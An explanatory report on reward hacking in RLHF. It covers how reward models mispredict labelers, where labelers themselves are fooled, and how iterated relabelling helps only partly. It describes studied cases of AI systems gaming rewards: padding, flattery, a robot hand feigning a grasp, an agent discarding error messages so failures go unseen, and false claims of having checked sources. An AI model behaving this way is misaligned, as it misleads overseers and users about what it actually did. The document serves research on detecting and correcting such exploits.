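# Which reward exploits fresh human labels can correct and which they cannot

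## What is a reward exploit, and what are fresh human labels meant to do about it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, then on language models, and ChatGPT made it famous. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates its effect with an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. A large model trained only on internet text supplies George W. Bush, then continues through Jeb Bush, John McCain and a convention on plant varieties, because it has only learned to continue text. A model that has also gone through RLHF and related training answers in two sentences and stops.

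RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train models to imitate good written answers and, in mathematics and code, reward them when a program confirms the result. Human preference matters most for qualities that no program can check.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI project that is the usual template for RLHF. The team hired 40 contractors, who first wrote sample answers for the model to imitate. RLHF itself then took three steps.

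In the first step, the contractors, or labelers, ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts. Ranking is much easier than writing an ideal answer, which is a large part of the method's appeal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) includes a real comparison from a public dataset. Someone asked two models who the South African president was. One replied "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the Ramaphosa answer, which was more current, longer and more cautious. The label does not record which of these differences led to the choice.

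In the second step, a reward model learns from the comparisons. Engineers take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, a score R for each answer. They then adjust the model until its scores predict the labelers' choices, usually through a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Say answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1. Then exp(1 − 2) is about 0.37, and the predicted chance that a labeler picks A is 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Training uses the formula in reverse, fitting the scores to labelers' choices. If labelers pick A nine times in ten, the best-fitting lead is the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2 points.

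The third step trains the policy, which is the model whose answers receive the reward. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts here and no human labels at all, so the reward model stood in for the labelers throughout. Developers usually add a brake, and the quantity that the policy maximises becomes

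R(answer) − β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

If the policy now produces an answer ten times as often as the starting model did, that answer loses 2.3β points. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

### Three rewards and the two gaps between them

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three quantities that are all called "reward". The true reward is what the developer wants, such as a correct answer or a program that works. Determining it usually takes experts with no time limit, which is too expensive to do at scale. The human reward is what labelers approve under real conditions, with limited time and whatever knowledge they have. The trained reward is what the reward model predicts labelers will approve.

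Published results do not always make clear which of the three they measure. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. That figure is a human reward. A preference rate alone cannot show whether a model is truthful, so Ouyang and colleagues had to test truthfulness separately.

A reward exploit is a way of earning more reward without doing the intended task better. The literature also calls it reward hacking, reward gaming or specification gaming. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the room for it as the true reward minus the reward that training actually uses. With all three rewards on one scale, that difference splits in two:

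true − trained = (human − trained) + (true − human)

The term "human − trained" is a prediction gap, where the reward model mispredicts how labelers would judge an answer, and "true − human" is a judgement gap, where the labelers themselves misjudge it.

Padding is a common exploit of the prediction gap. Suppose longer answers tended to win the original comparisons, mostly because they contained more information, and the reward model learned to favor length. The policy now answers a question about how long to boil an egg with four repetitive paragraphs. The reward model scores this highly, but a labeler comparing it with "about eight minutes" would choose the short answer.

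In a judgement gap, the labelers themselves approve a bad output. For example, a policy asked when two countries signed a treaty might give the wrong year in calm, exact prose, with a plausible detail about the ceremony. A labeler with a few minutes and no reference book approves the answer. The reward model correctly predicted that approval, so as a model of the labelers it has no error to fix. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a robotics case in which people judged a simulated hand from flat images. The hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the object and the viewers, which looked the same to them as grasping it.

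The same habit can fall into either gap, depending on whether the labeler would mark down the particular answer. Four repetitive paragraphs about an egg will annoy a labeler, but a little extra length can pass for thoroughness and win human approval too.

### Why the reward model fails on new outputs

The prediction gap matters because it doesn't stay small wherever the policy goes. This is partly because labelers see only a minute fraction of the answers a language model could write. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) points out that many different scoring functions fit such a sample perfectly, and that nearly all of them are wrong elsewhere. The South African comparison is as consistent with a function that rewards length, or advice to consult a recent source, as with one that rewards correctness. More comparisons rule some of these functions out, but only if the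 sample includes answers that have one feature without the other, such as long answers that are bad and short ones that are good.

The other part of the reason is that a reward model can be accurate on average and still overrate a few unusual answers, and training steers the policy toward those answers. This is why Liu and colleagues argue that accuracy on held-out comparisons is not enough, because it measures the reward model on the old distribution of answers while training shifts the policy away from it.

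*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows the mechanism in a toy case where one prompt has three possible answers, with true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The starting model writes each of the two better answers 49% of the time and the worst one 2% of the time. The reward model's score is 60% true quality and 40% some irrelevant feature. That feature has a value of 1 in the worst answer and 0 in the others, so the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The reward model ranks the two common answers in the right order, and its only mistake is to score the rare, worst answer above both.

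Training with the brake described above multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. With those scores, this gives the following averages.

| | Share of the worst answer | Average trained reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Moderate training (β = 0.1) | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Hard training (β = 0.02) | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

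Moderate training moves the policy from the middling answer to the good one, and the true reward rises with the trained reward. Under hard training, the trained reward keeps rising while the true reward falls below where it started. Overoptimisation is training past the point where the true reward starts to fall even though the trained reward is still rising. A developer who watched only the trained reward would see steady improvement in all three rows.

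The KL penalty therefore limits the damage, but a β large enough to keep the policy away from every error in the reward model also prevents much of the improvement that training was meant to produce.

### What fresh labels change

If the reward model fails because the policy has moved away from the labelled answers, the natural repair is to collect fresh labels, which are new human judgements of the current policy's outputs, and retrain the reward model on them. In the toy case, about 4 in 100 pairs of answers drawn from the starting model contain the worst answer and a better one. After hard training, about 24 in 100 do. The policy now gives the worst answer more often because it is exploiting the reward model's error, so labelers who can tell quality 0.4 from quality 0.9 will mark the difference in many more comparisons.

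Iterated RLHF repeats the cycle of collecting labels on the newest policy, retraining the reward model, and retraining the policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes its purpose as bringing the current policy's outputs back inside the reward model's training data. Ouyang and colleagues had already noted that their steps could be repeated, although most of their comparisons came from models not yet trained with reinforcement learning. For the chat model in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta gathered comparisons in weekly batches and collected preferences on the latest version before each new round of tuning, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on outputs unlike those it was trained on.

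How often to relabel is a practical compromise. According to Casper and colleagues, relabelling too often wastes information still left in the old labels, while relabelling too rarely lets the policy drift into regions where the reward model is unreliable. Cost is also a factor. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000, with delivery over about six weeks.

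A fresh label is still a sample of the human reward, which limits what any number of labels can correct. In the treaty example, suppose labelers prefer a confident answer with the wrong year to a hesitant answer with the right one eight times in ten. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly must score the wrong answer log 4, or about 1.4 points, higher. Ten times as many labels from the same people, under the same conditions, would give a more precise estimate of that difference, but the wrong answer would still score higher, and the next policy would train on that reward.

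Correctly collected fresh labels can make the reward model match the labelers more closely, but the new model will also learn the labelers' mistakes. The correction holds for answers like those just labelled, and the next round of training changes the policy again. Lambert argues that RLHF can never fully solve overoptimisation, and Casper and colleagues count both a reward model's errors outside its data and people's susceptibility to being misled among the method's fundamental limits. New comparisons contain the information needed to correct a reward model that mispredicts the labelers, but when the labelers themselves are wrong, that information has to come from a better-placed labeler or a check that doesn't depend on one.

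For a fresh label to count against an exploit, then, the labeler must notice it, among other conditions. A labeler who reads with ordinary care can see some exploits in the text itself, such as padding, repetition, stock phrases, and headings and bullet points that organise nothing. Other exploits take expertise, time, running the code or a known right answer to detect. Examples include code that passes the obvious tests but fails on unusual inputs, a citation to a paper that doesn't exist, and a fluent argument with one false step.

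Flattery is hard to place in either group because readers can see it but may like it. Lambert describes sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering the user, as harder to detect and to reduce in training than verbosity and formatting. An exploit's group also depends on the labeler's skill, time and tools. A student with ten minutes and no way to run a faulty program can miss an error that an engineer with the full set of tests would find at once.

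## What has to happen for a fresh label to count against an exploit?

Noticing an exploit is one of six things that have to go right before fresh labels can remove it:

1. The exploit appears among the sampled answers.
2. The rival answer in the comparison lacks it.
3. The labeler notices it.
4. The labeler counts it against the answer.
5. The reward model learns a feature that carries over to new answers.
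6. The policy can unlearn the habit.

The list is this report's own analysis, although researchers have studied most of its parts separately. To illustrate all six, suppose a policy has learned to write "I checked this figure against the source" when it has checked nothing, because answers with that line earn more reward.

### Where the correction can fail

If the policy adds the line to one answer in 1,000, a batch of 2,000 comparisons will contain about four examples, which is very little for a reward model to learn from. An exploit that depends on the prompt can be even harder to catch. If the policy adds the line only when someone asks about company accounts, a batch without such questions will contain no examples. Training makes an exploit that earns high reward more common, so this problem often shrinks by itself, as it did with the worst answer in the toy case. When it doesn't, developers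 have to search for the exploit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends adversarial prompts and repeated data collection for finding a policy's unusual outputs.

An exploit can also become so common that few comparisons could count against it. If both answers in a pair contain the line, its effect on their scores cancels out, and the labeler chooses between them on other grounds. When a share q of answers contains the line, the probability that exactly one answer in a random pair contains it is 2q(1 − q). That is half of all pairs when q is 50%, but fewer than 10% when q is 95%, and 2% when q is 99%. Developers can get more such pairs by comparing the current policy's answers with those of an older policy or a different model.

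Then the labeler has to notice that the line is false, which takes a record of what the policy did, or at least a look at the source. Casper and colleagues point out that labelers are often paid per example, which gives them a reason to hurry. More time doesn't always help, though. They cite an experiment in which people with unlimited time still missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

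A labeler who notices the exploit may still choose the answer, perhaps because the figure happens to be right or the rival answer is badly written. According to Casper and colleagues, instructions to pick text that satisfies certain constraints can also lead people to prefer evasive answers with little substance.

If no comparison pairs an answer that uses the exploit with one that doesn't, the labels contain no information about the exploit, and the reward model keeps whatever error it had. If the labeler sees such a pair but misses the exploit, or likes it, the label can count in the exploit's favor.

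A correct label can still train a reward model to penalise the wrong thing. The model's input is usually only the text, which doesn't show whether the policy checked the source. The model may learn to penalise the words "I checked", after which the next policy writes "verified" instead. It may also penalise a policy that did check. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces some reward models' reliance on surface features to their training data. Its remedy is to add pairs in which one answer exaggerates the feature and is explicitly labelled as worse. This works better for a fault such as padding, which is wholly in the text, than for a false claim about an unseen action.

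Finally, the policy has to change. Suppose the next round starts from a model that adds the line 90% of the time, and the new reward model takes half a point off for it. If the answers are otherwise equally good, the formula from the toy case gives a new rate of about 6% when β is 0.1, but 77% when β is 0.5, because a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, including its bad habits. The policy also needs to be capable of a better behavior. If it can't look up sources, a penalty can teach it to drop the claim but not to check the figure.

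### How much noticing is enough?

Some illustrative numbers show how the detection rate decides what the reward model learns. Pair an answer that contains the false claim with an otherwise similar answer that doesn't. When the labeler misses the exploit, the exploiting answer looks more reliable and wins 65% of comparisons. When the labeler notices it, that answer wins 10%. At a detection rate of d, it wins this share overall:

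0.65 × (1 − d) + 0.10 × d = 0.65 − 0.55d

Each answer wins 50% of the time when d is 0.15/0.55, or about 27%. The reward model turns each win rate into a difference in score, equal to the natural logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses.

| Detection rate | Exploiting answer wins | Score the reward model learns for the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | +0.62 |
| 15% | 56.75% | +0.27 |
| 27% | 50% | 0 |
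| 50% | 37.5% | −0.51 |
| 100% | 10% | −2.20 |

If labelers catch the exploit 15% of the time and penalize it heavily when they do, the reward model still learns a bonus for it.

The break-even rate rises with the exploit's appeal. If the exploiting answer won 80% of comparisons when unnoticed, labelers would have to notice it 43% of the time. The rate also rises if labelers are lenient toward exploits they notice. If the answer wins 65% of comparisons when unnoticed and labelers who notice the exploit still choose it 40% of the time, the break-even rate is 60%. If those labelers choose it at least half the time, as they might with flattery, no detection rate is high enough.

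As in the treaty example, collecting more labels doesn't change any of these figures. At 15% detection, the standard error of the measured win rate (the typical size of its chance error) is about 5 percentage points with 100 labels and about 0.5 points with 10,000. The underlying win rate is 56.75% in both cases, so the larger sample is less likely to show the exploit losing by luck: the chance is about 7% with 100 labels and practically zero with 10,000. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) distinguishes such chance errors from systematic ones: neural networks often tolerate a good deal of random label noise, but standard training doesn't remove errors that all push in one direction.

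Majority voting can raise an exploit's win rate. If three labelers judge each pair independently, each detecting the exploit 15% of the time, the exploiting answer wins 60% of majority votes, compared with 57% of single judgements. Repeated judgements from one reviewer may add nothing. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) tested AI models that review code for computer chips. For three of them, taking the majority of five verdicts on each piece of code left accuracy level or slightly lower, because all five verdicts agreed on more than 90% of items.

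Having labelers share what they find is more promising. If three labelers each have an independent chance of noticing the exploit, at least one will notice it 39% of the time. If that person tells the other two before they choose, detection rises above break-even and the exploit's win rate drops to about 44%. But this requires labelers who miss different things. In a blind spot, they all miss the error for the same reason, so a third labeler adds little.

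*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that correcting labels statistically for labelers' errors takes more than one noise model with extra parameters, because different kinds of inconsistency need different treatment. There is also a more basic limit, which is clearest when labelers see only part of what happened.

### Labelers who see only part of what happened

The simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an early demonstration of RLHF in which people chose between short video clips. OpenAI's method already kept requesting new comparisons as behavior improved, so fresh labels alone did not fix the problem. The team fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let labelers judge depth.

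*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general theory of such cases. A policy acts in a series of steps, and its return is the total true reward over all of them. Suppose first that a labeler sees every step and chooses between runs according to the Bradley-Terry formula. With unlimited comparisons, a developer would know exactly how often the labeler prefers any run to any other, and could convert each frequency into a difference in return. These differences determine all the returns up to a shared added constant. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best, so under full observation enough labels would let the developer identify the best policy.

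Now let the labeler see only a log. The labeler considers what might have produced it, gives each possibility a probability, and judges the run by its average return over those possibilities. Ordinary RLHF treats these choices as judgements of what really happened, so it learns an apparent return:

apparent return = true return + overestimate − underestimate

Training optimizes for the policy with the highest apparent return. If that policy isn't truly the best, it must look better than the one that is. By the equation, this can happen only if labelers overestimate it more than the best policy, underestimate it less, or both.

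Lang and colleagues name two failures. Deceptive inflation occurs when a policy's apparent return rises and labelers overestimate the policy more. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. Overjustification occurs when labelers underestimate a policy less, but its true return falls because of what it does to make its good work visible. Lang's blog post on the paper, also called *When Your AIs Deceive You*, compares overjustification to a child who vacuums whichever room the parents are in. The parents see more of the cleaning, but no more cleaning gets done, and the child gets in their way.

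The post also applies the theory to answers that are either right or wrong, where an overestimate is a false positive and an underestimate is a false negative. If training raises approval without changing how often the policy is right, labelers must be accepting more wrong answers, rejecting fewer right ones, or both.

The paper's main example is an AI agent that installs software while a person reads the log. The agent first installs graphics drivers, for a reward of 1. It can stop there, or try to install CUDA, a package that runs calculations on graphics chips. Success adds 10 to the reward and a visible failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add a short command that discards error messages. A hidden failure subtracts 5 plus an extra penalty r, since people dislike having failures hidden from them.

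A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers. Suppose r is 1 and a labeler who sees that log thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure. The labeler then values the log at −2, the average of 1 and −5.

| What happened | What the log shows | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stops after the drivers | Drivers installed | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA installs | Drivers and CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
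| CUDA fails, error visible | Drivers installed, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails, error hidden | Drivers installed | −5 | −2 |

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. If the agent leaves errors visible, its true and apparent average returns are both 3.5. If it hides them, its true average return falls to 3 but its apparent return rises to 4.5, so RLHF teaches it to hide errors. This happens whenever the labeler's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), which is 83% here. Even a labeler who strongly suspects a cover-up will still reward it, because a missing error message might be innocent, whereas a visible error definitely means failure.

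More suspicion can also backfire. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the drivers. But if the labeler's suspicion rises to 90%, stopping looks like a hidden failure and has an apparent return of −4.4, while a visible attempt averages −2.5. RLHF therefore picks overjustification, where the agent tries an installation that will probably fail just to show that it isn't hiding anything.

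So far the training method has ignored the labeler's limited view. A developer who knew exactly what labelers believe on seeing each log could try to work backwards to the true return. Lang and colleagues prove that this works, up to the harmless constant, exactly when

ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

The set im Γ contains every pattern of returns that some assignment of rewards to individual states could produce. The set ker B contains every change to the returns that leaves the labeler's expected return the same for all possible logs. If a nonzero change belongs to both sets, two different true rewards lead to identical labels, and no amount of feedback can distinguish them.

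The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was discarding error messages. If the labeler thinks the two cases are equally likely, the labels determine only the average of their rewards. The true reward is 10 in both cases, but a reward of −90 for keeping error messages and 110 for discarding them would also fit the labels perfectly. A policy trained on those rewards would discard errors.

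A second example in the paper passes. The agent there installs Python and may then try to install NumPy, a mathematics package that leaves no message when it installs successfully, so a short log could mean that the NumPy installation succeeded or that the agent never tried it. The developer can learn the value of making no attempt from other logs, subtract its share from the labeler's average for the short log, and recover the value of success.

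*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the approach to labelers who see everything but lack the competence to judge it, such as someone reading a difficult proof. The method treats each label as a judgment of what the labeler believed had happened. If people approved of the robot hand because they thought it had grasped the ball, their approval shows that they value grasping. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can model people's beliefs precisely, and propose using large AI models to build a broader approximation. The method is still theoretical, and giving labelers a better view, as OpenAI did with its white lines, is the more practical fix.

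### Measuring what labelers miss

A developer can't calculate the detection rate from the labels alone, because an answer with an unnoticed error is labeled the same way as a good one. One way to measure the rate is to plant known errors and count how many of them labelers find. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI did this with code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and explained each one as if they had caught it in a review. They also checked each bug against an AI critic and were asked to keep those it missed at least one time in three. Other contractors then reviewed the altered code, and comparing their reviews with the explanations showed whether they had found the planted bug or complained about something else.

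A test like this should also include correct answers, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every faulty one. In Mahmud's study, GPT-4.1 missed fewer than 2% of faulty chip modules but also rejected 59% of the correct ones.

The other method is to have experts relabel a sample without a time limit and treat their verdicts as gold labels. The sample must include answers that the original labelers approved, because those contain the errors they missed. The experts must also be better placed to find errors than the original labelers were. McAleese and colleagues re-examined ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When an AI critic flagged a problem and contractors could read its critique, they found a serious fault in 24% of cases. A second contractor without this help gave a comparably poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures come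 from different selections of answers, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure how much the critic helped, but agreement between two ordinary labelers is clearly weak evidence that an answer is sound.

Some software testers estimate how many bugs two reviewers missed by counting how many they both found. If one finds 20 bugs, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30. In a blog post on the method, Cook says its most questionable assumption is that all bugs are equally hard to find. Bugs that neither reviewer can spot don't affect the estimate.

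Planted errors have a similar weakness, because they may be easier to find than natural ones. In Mahmud's comparison on the same 42 chip designs, twelve AI reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. A likely reason is that a planted bug often changes one visible symbol, while a real one sits in code that a model generated to look right. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) found a wider gap in a system that screens AI answers to database questions. The system blocked at least 70% of every kind of planted error, but only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. Part of that gap is misleading, because the system already blocked at least a third of the answers used for the planted errors before they were altered. Both studies tested automated reviewers, so the size of the gap could differ for people.

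How well a bug is planted matters a great deal. *BuggyMLE* (2026) grades planted bugs in machine learning code for realism, from open sabotage with an invented excuse in the comments to slips that an honest engineer might make. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 people with Python experience told synthetic bugs from real ones with 55% accuracy, barely better than guessing. This shows that the bugs look natural once someone points to them, but it doesn't measure how easily a reviewer would find them unprompted.

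Planted errors can also be harder than natural ones. McAleese and colleagues report that people had more difficulty with the bugs they inserted than with the natural bugs they used for comparison. But those natural bugs were all ones a labeler had already caught, and the natural errors that matter most here are the ones nobody caught.

The direction of the bias matters most near the break-even point. Suppose labelers find 35% of planted false claims but only 20% of natural ones. With the win rates used above, the planted test predicts that the exploiting answer will win only about 46% of comparisons. In the real data it wins 54%, so the reward model learns to favor it.

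## How far does relabelling get when every label is right?

If labelers notice every exploit and always mark it down, the judgement gap is zero, and relabelling only has to keep the reward model consistent with their judgements as the policy changes. Researchers can test this case cheaply by replacing the labelers with a program that has access to the right answers.

### Labels that go out of date

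Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ran such a test on Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A program supplied the labels by comparing clips of play and always preferring the one with the higher game reward. The full method requested labels throughout training. When the team instead collected all the labels at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part led to bizarre behavior. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so they played endless volleys. This is probably because an untrained player loses most points, so the early clips showed many points being lost and few being won.

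In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found a related problem in Anthropic's early chat models. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies on the first model's scores and checked those policies with the second model. The two models' scores agreed at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the first model began to give higher scores than the second, a sign that the policies were exploiting errors specific to the first model.

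The team blamed a shortage of high-scoring answers in the reward model's training data. About once a week, they had crowdworkers compare answers from their newest policies, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of a policy's answers, so they deployed several versions at once to keep the comparisons varied.

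To check that the gain didn't come from extra data, Bai and colleagues compared two training runs. One used 44,000 comparisons of answers mostly from early models. The other used the same number, but two-thirds involved answers from improved models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the second run. But the final reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices less accurately on answers from the newest policies (67%) than on those from the early models (74%). Bai and colleagues attribute this to good answers being harder to tell apart.

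Both papers describe older systems, one game-playing agents and the other chat models from 2022 with up to 52 billion parameters. Bai's comparison also measures the human reward rather than the true reward.

### Four rounds with a flawless labeler

Wolf and colleagues tracked overoptimisation across rounds of relabelling. A large "gold" reward model supplied all the labels and measured the true reward. They adapted the set-up of *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which explains that the gold model should be much larger than the reward models being trained because real human preferences are too complex for a limited network to capture fully.

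The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and the reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions and the gold model picked the better one. The team then trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning against it. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds and one with four.

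They plotted the gold score against the policy's KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. It is the average of the log term that β multiplies in the policy's reward. A KL of 200 is large enough that, in an answer of 256 tokens (the maximum length here), each token is on average about 2.2 times as likely as it was under the starting model. The KL penalty did little to prevent such a large move because β was 0.0001, so a KL of 200 lowered the policy's reward by only 0.02 points.

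In the first round, the policy collapsed past a KL of about 200, and its gold score fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model kept positive gold scores even at high KL. The gap between the trained reward and the gold score narrowed with each round, but for most methods the gains levelled off after three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every configuration.

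The average scores also don't show all of the remaining error. Wolf and colleagues compared the distribution of scores from each reward model with the gold model's distribution, after putting both on the same scale. The mismatch grew again at high KL in every round, and it grew fastest in the first. A plausible explanation is that each batch of labels corrects the errors the previous policy exploited but leaves others that the next policy can exploit.

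More rounds of relabelling and retraining would not necessarily correct the reward model fully. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem that repeated retraining settles on a stable reward model if certain conditions hold. One of its conditions is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning can violate that condition. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one scores 0.01 points higher. With β at 0.0001, the best policy chooses the higher-scoring answer practically every time. If retraining then shifts the difference by 0.02 points in favour of the other answer, the best policy switches almost completely to that answer.

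The gold model defines the truth in this experiment, so its labels can't be wrong. If it scores padded answers higher, padding counts as real improvement. The results are therefore evidence only about the prediction gap, and they can't show what relabelling does about errors that people miss. Even for the prediction gap, the figures may not carry over to commercial systems, which use much larger reward models and many more labels.

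### What to carry from one round to the next

After the first round, a developer has to decide what to do with each of the old labels, the old reward models and the old policy. Wolf and colleagues compared the main options.

| Decision | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the new reward model | Newest only; an equal sample from each round; all rounds pooled | Pooling works best, especially at a KL of 50 to 200 |
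| Reward for the new policy | Newest reward model; average score from all of them; lowest score from any; one model with averaged weights | Little difference with 70-million-parameter reward models |
| Starting point for the new policy | Original model; last policy; a blend of earlier starting point and last policy | The original model is the most robust |

In the first comparison, some reward models were trained on only the newest labels and others on an equal sample from each round. Neither kind was trained on more comparisons than in the first round, yet their policies still avoided the collapse. Fresh labels therefore help even when the dataset doesn't grow, as they did in Bai's experiment. The newest-only result is the one based on four seeds.

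By the fourth round, pooling had given the reward model 4,000 comparisons to learn from instead of 1,000, and Wolf and colleagues credit the larger dataset for the pooled model's advantage. Old labels may also help the model keep penalising exploits from earlier rounds, although the experiment doesn't isolate that effect. The drawback is that training takes longer every round.

Combining reward models was meant to bring similar benefits without retraining on all the old data. Combining small reward models did no better than using the newest one alone, but with 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one came close to the results of pooling labels by the fourth round. Both methods require running every past reward model during policy training.

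*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports that training with an ensemble of reward models from different model families produced answers that a judge rated below those from training with no added safeguard. So did training with a length penalty. Random audits worked better. A trusted gold reward checks some of the policy's answers during training, and bad answers incur a fine. For a policy that always cheats, checking 10% of answers with a 1-point fine gives the same expected fine as checking 1% with a 10-point fine. At a fixed expected fine, frequent mild audits improved the answers, while rare severe ones barely changed them. When a developer can get only a limited number of correct judgements, this favors spreading them thinly over the whole of training.

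### Why an overoptimised policy is hard to rescue

Steady improvement depended on which model the policy started from in each round. Wolf and colleagues sampled labels equally from all rounds in two sets of runs. Policies that restarted from the original model improved every round, but those that continued from the previous round's policy overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score no higher than zero in the third and fourth.

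Wolf and colleagues say the old policy's bad habits persisted because its answers had lost variety. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the policy produces, and after long training a policy produces nearly the same kind of answer every time. A large β can also preserve an old policy's bad habits, but β was tiny here.

Suppose the original model avoids an exploit in half of its answers, and the overoptimised policy avoids it in 1 answer in 100,000. In a batch of 256 answers, the original model would produce about 128 without the exploit, while the overoptimised policy would produce one about every 390 batches. A corrected reward model would score that answer highly, but it would almost never appear in training to be reinforced.

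Restarting from the original model restores the variety, and the corrected reward model then applies before the bad habit has formed. The price is that each round discards the previous policy's progress. Wolf and colleagues also tried a compromise, which averages the weights of two models:

new starting point = (1 − η) × previous starting point + η × last trained policy

Setting η to 1 is the same as continuing from the last policy, and smaller values undo part of the last round's training. The blended policies improved steadily on average and did better with larger reward models, but blending didn't recover the runs that had overoptimised most severely. Stopping each round before the damage becomes severe would make continuing from the last policy safer, but a developer needs something other than the trained reward to know when to stop.

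### Right labels that teach the wrong lesson

Correct labels can still leave out information the reward model needs. Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. For the data on harmful behavior, crowdworkers had chosen the more harmful of two answers, so the reward model learned what to avoid but little about what a thoughtful reply to a sensitive question looks like. More labels of that kind would have left out the same information. The team partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help, and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best answer instead.

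Another obstacle is a reward model too simple to represent the labels. Suppose answers of one, two, three and four paragraphs have true quality 0, 2, 3 and 2, and the reward model can only fit a straight line to length. The first policy writes one or two paragraphs. Correct labels favor the longer answers, so the line slopes upward and the next policy writes four. The developer then labels answers of three and four paragraphs. A line fitted to these labels alone slopes downward, so the next policy writes one. Pooling both sets of labels gives a gentler upward slope, so the policy writes four paragraphs again. The policy never settles on three paragraphs, the best length, even though every label was right.

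Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study this feedback loop mathematically. In their basic model, the reward model learns directly from the true reward of each answer the policy writes. Even then, retraining can reinforce the errors that the policy exploits, particularly when the reward model is too small to represent the true reward. They trace the failure to something that ordinary training ignores. A policy that took future retraining into account would maximise

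current score + effect of this answer on the policy's scores after retraining

An overrated answer scores well now, but labelling it should lower the scores of similar answers later. Ordinary training optimizes only the current score. Gauthier and colleagues add a penalty that approximates the later effect, and they report better answers than standard iterated RLHF in a test with a 1-billion-parameter language model. Their proof assumes that reward model training has a single best solution, which is generally not true for large neural networks. Wolf's reward models were 100 times smaller than the gold model and still improved over four rounds, so a limited reward model doesn't always lead to collapse.

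Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Wolf's experiment with people labelling every round. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) come closest in *Alignment Tampering*, which uses a similar procedure with labels from GPT-4.1. They first trained a policy to link quality with an irrelevant habit. When a prompt contained "can you", the policy wrote roughly equal numbers of good answers that mentioned "AI" and poor answers that didn't.

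GPT-4.1 correctly preferred the good answers. In 41% of the comparisons, only the winning answer contained "AI", and in 0.1% only the losing one did. A survey of human labelers found a similar pattern, with figures of 36% and 1.3%. The reward model learned from these labels to favor the word itself. Given two otherwise similar answers, it scored the one with "AI" higher 77% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the share of the policy's answers containing the word rose from 19% to nearly 100%.

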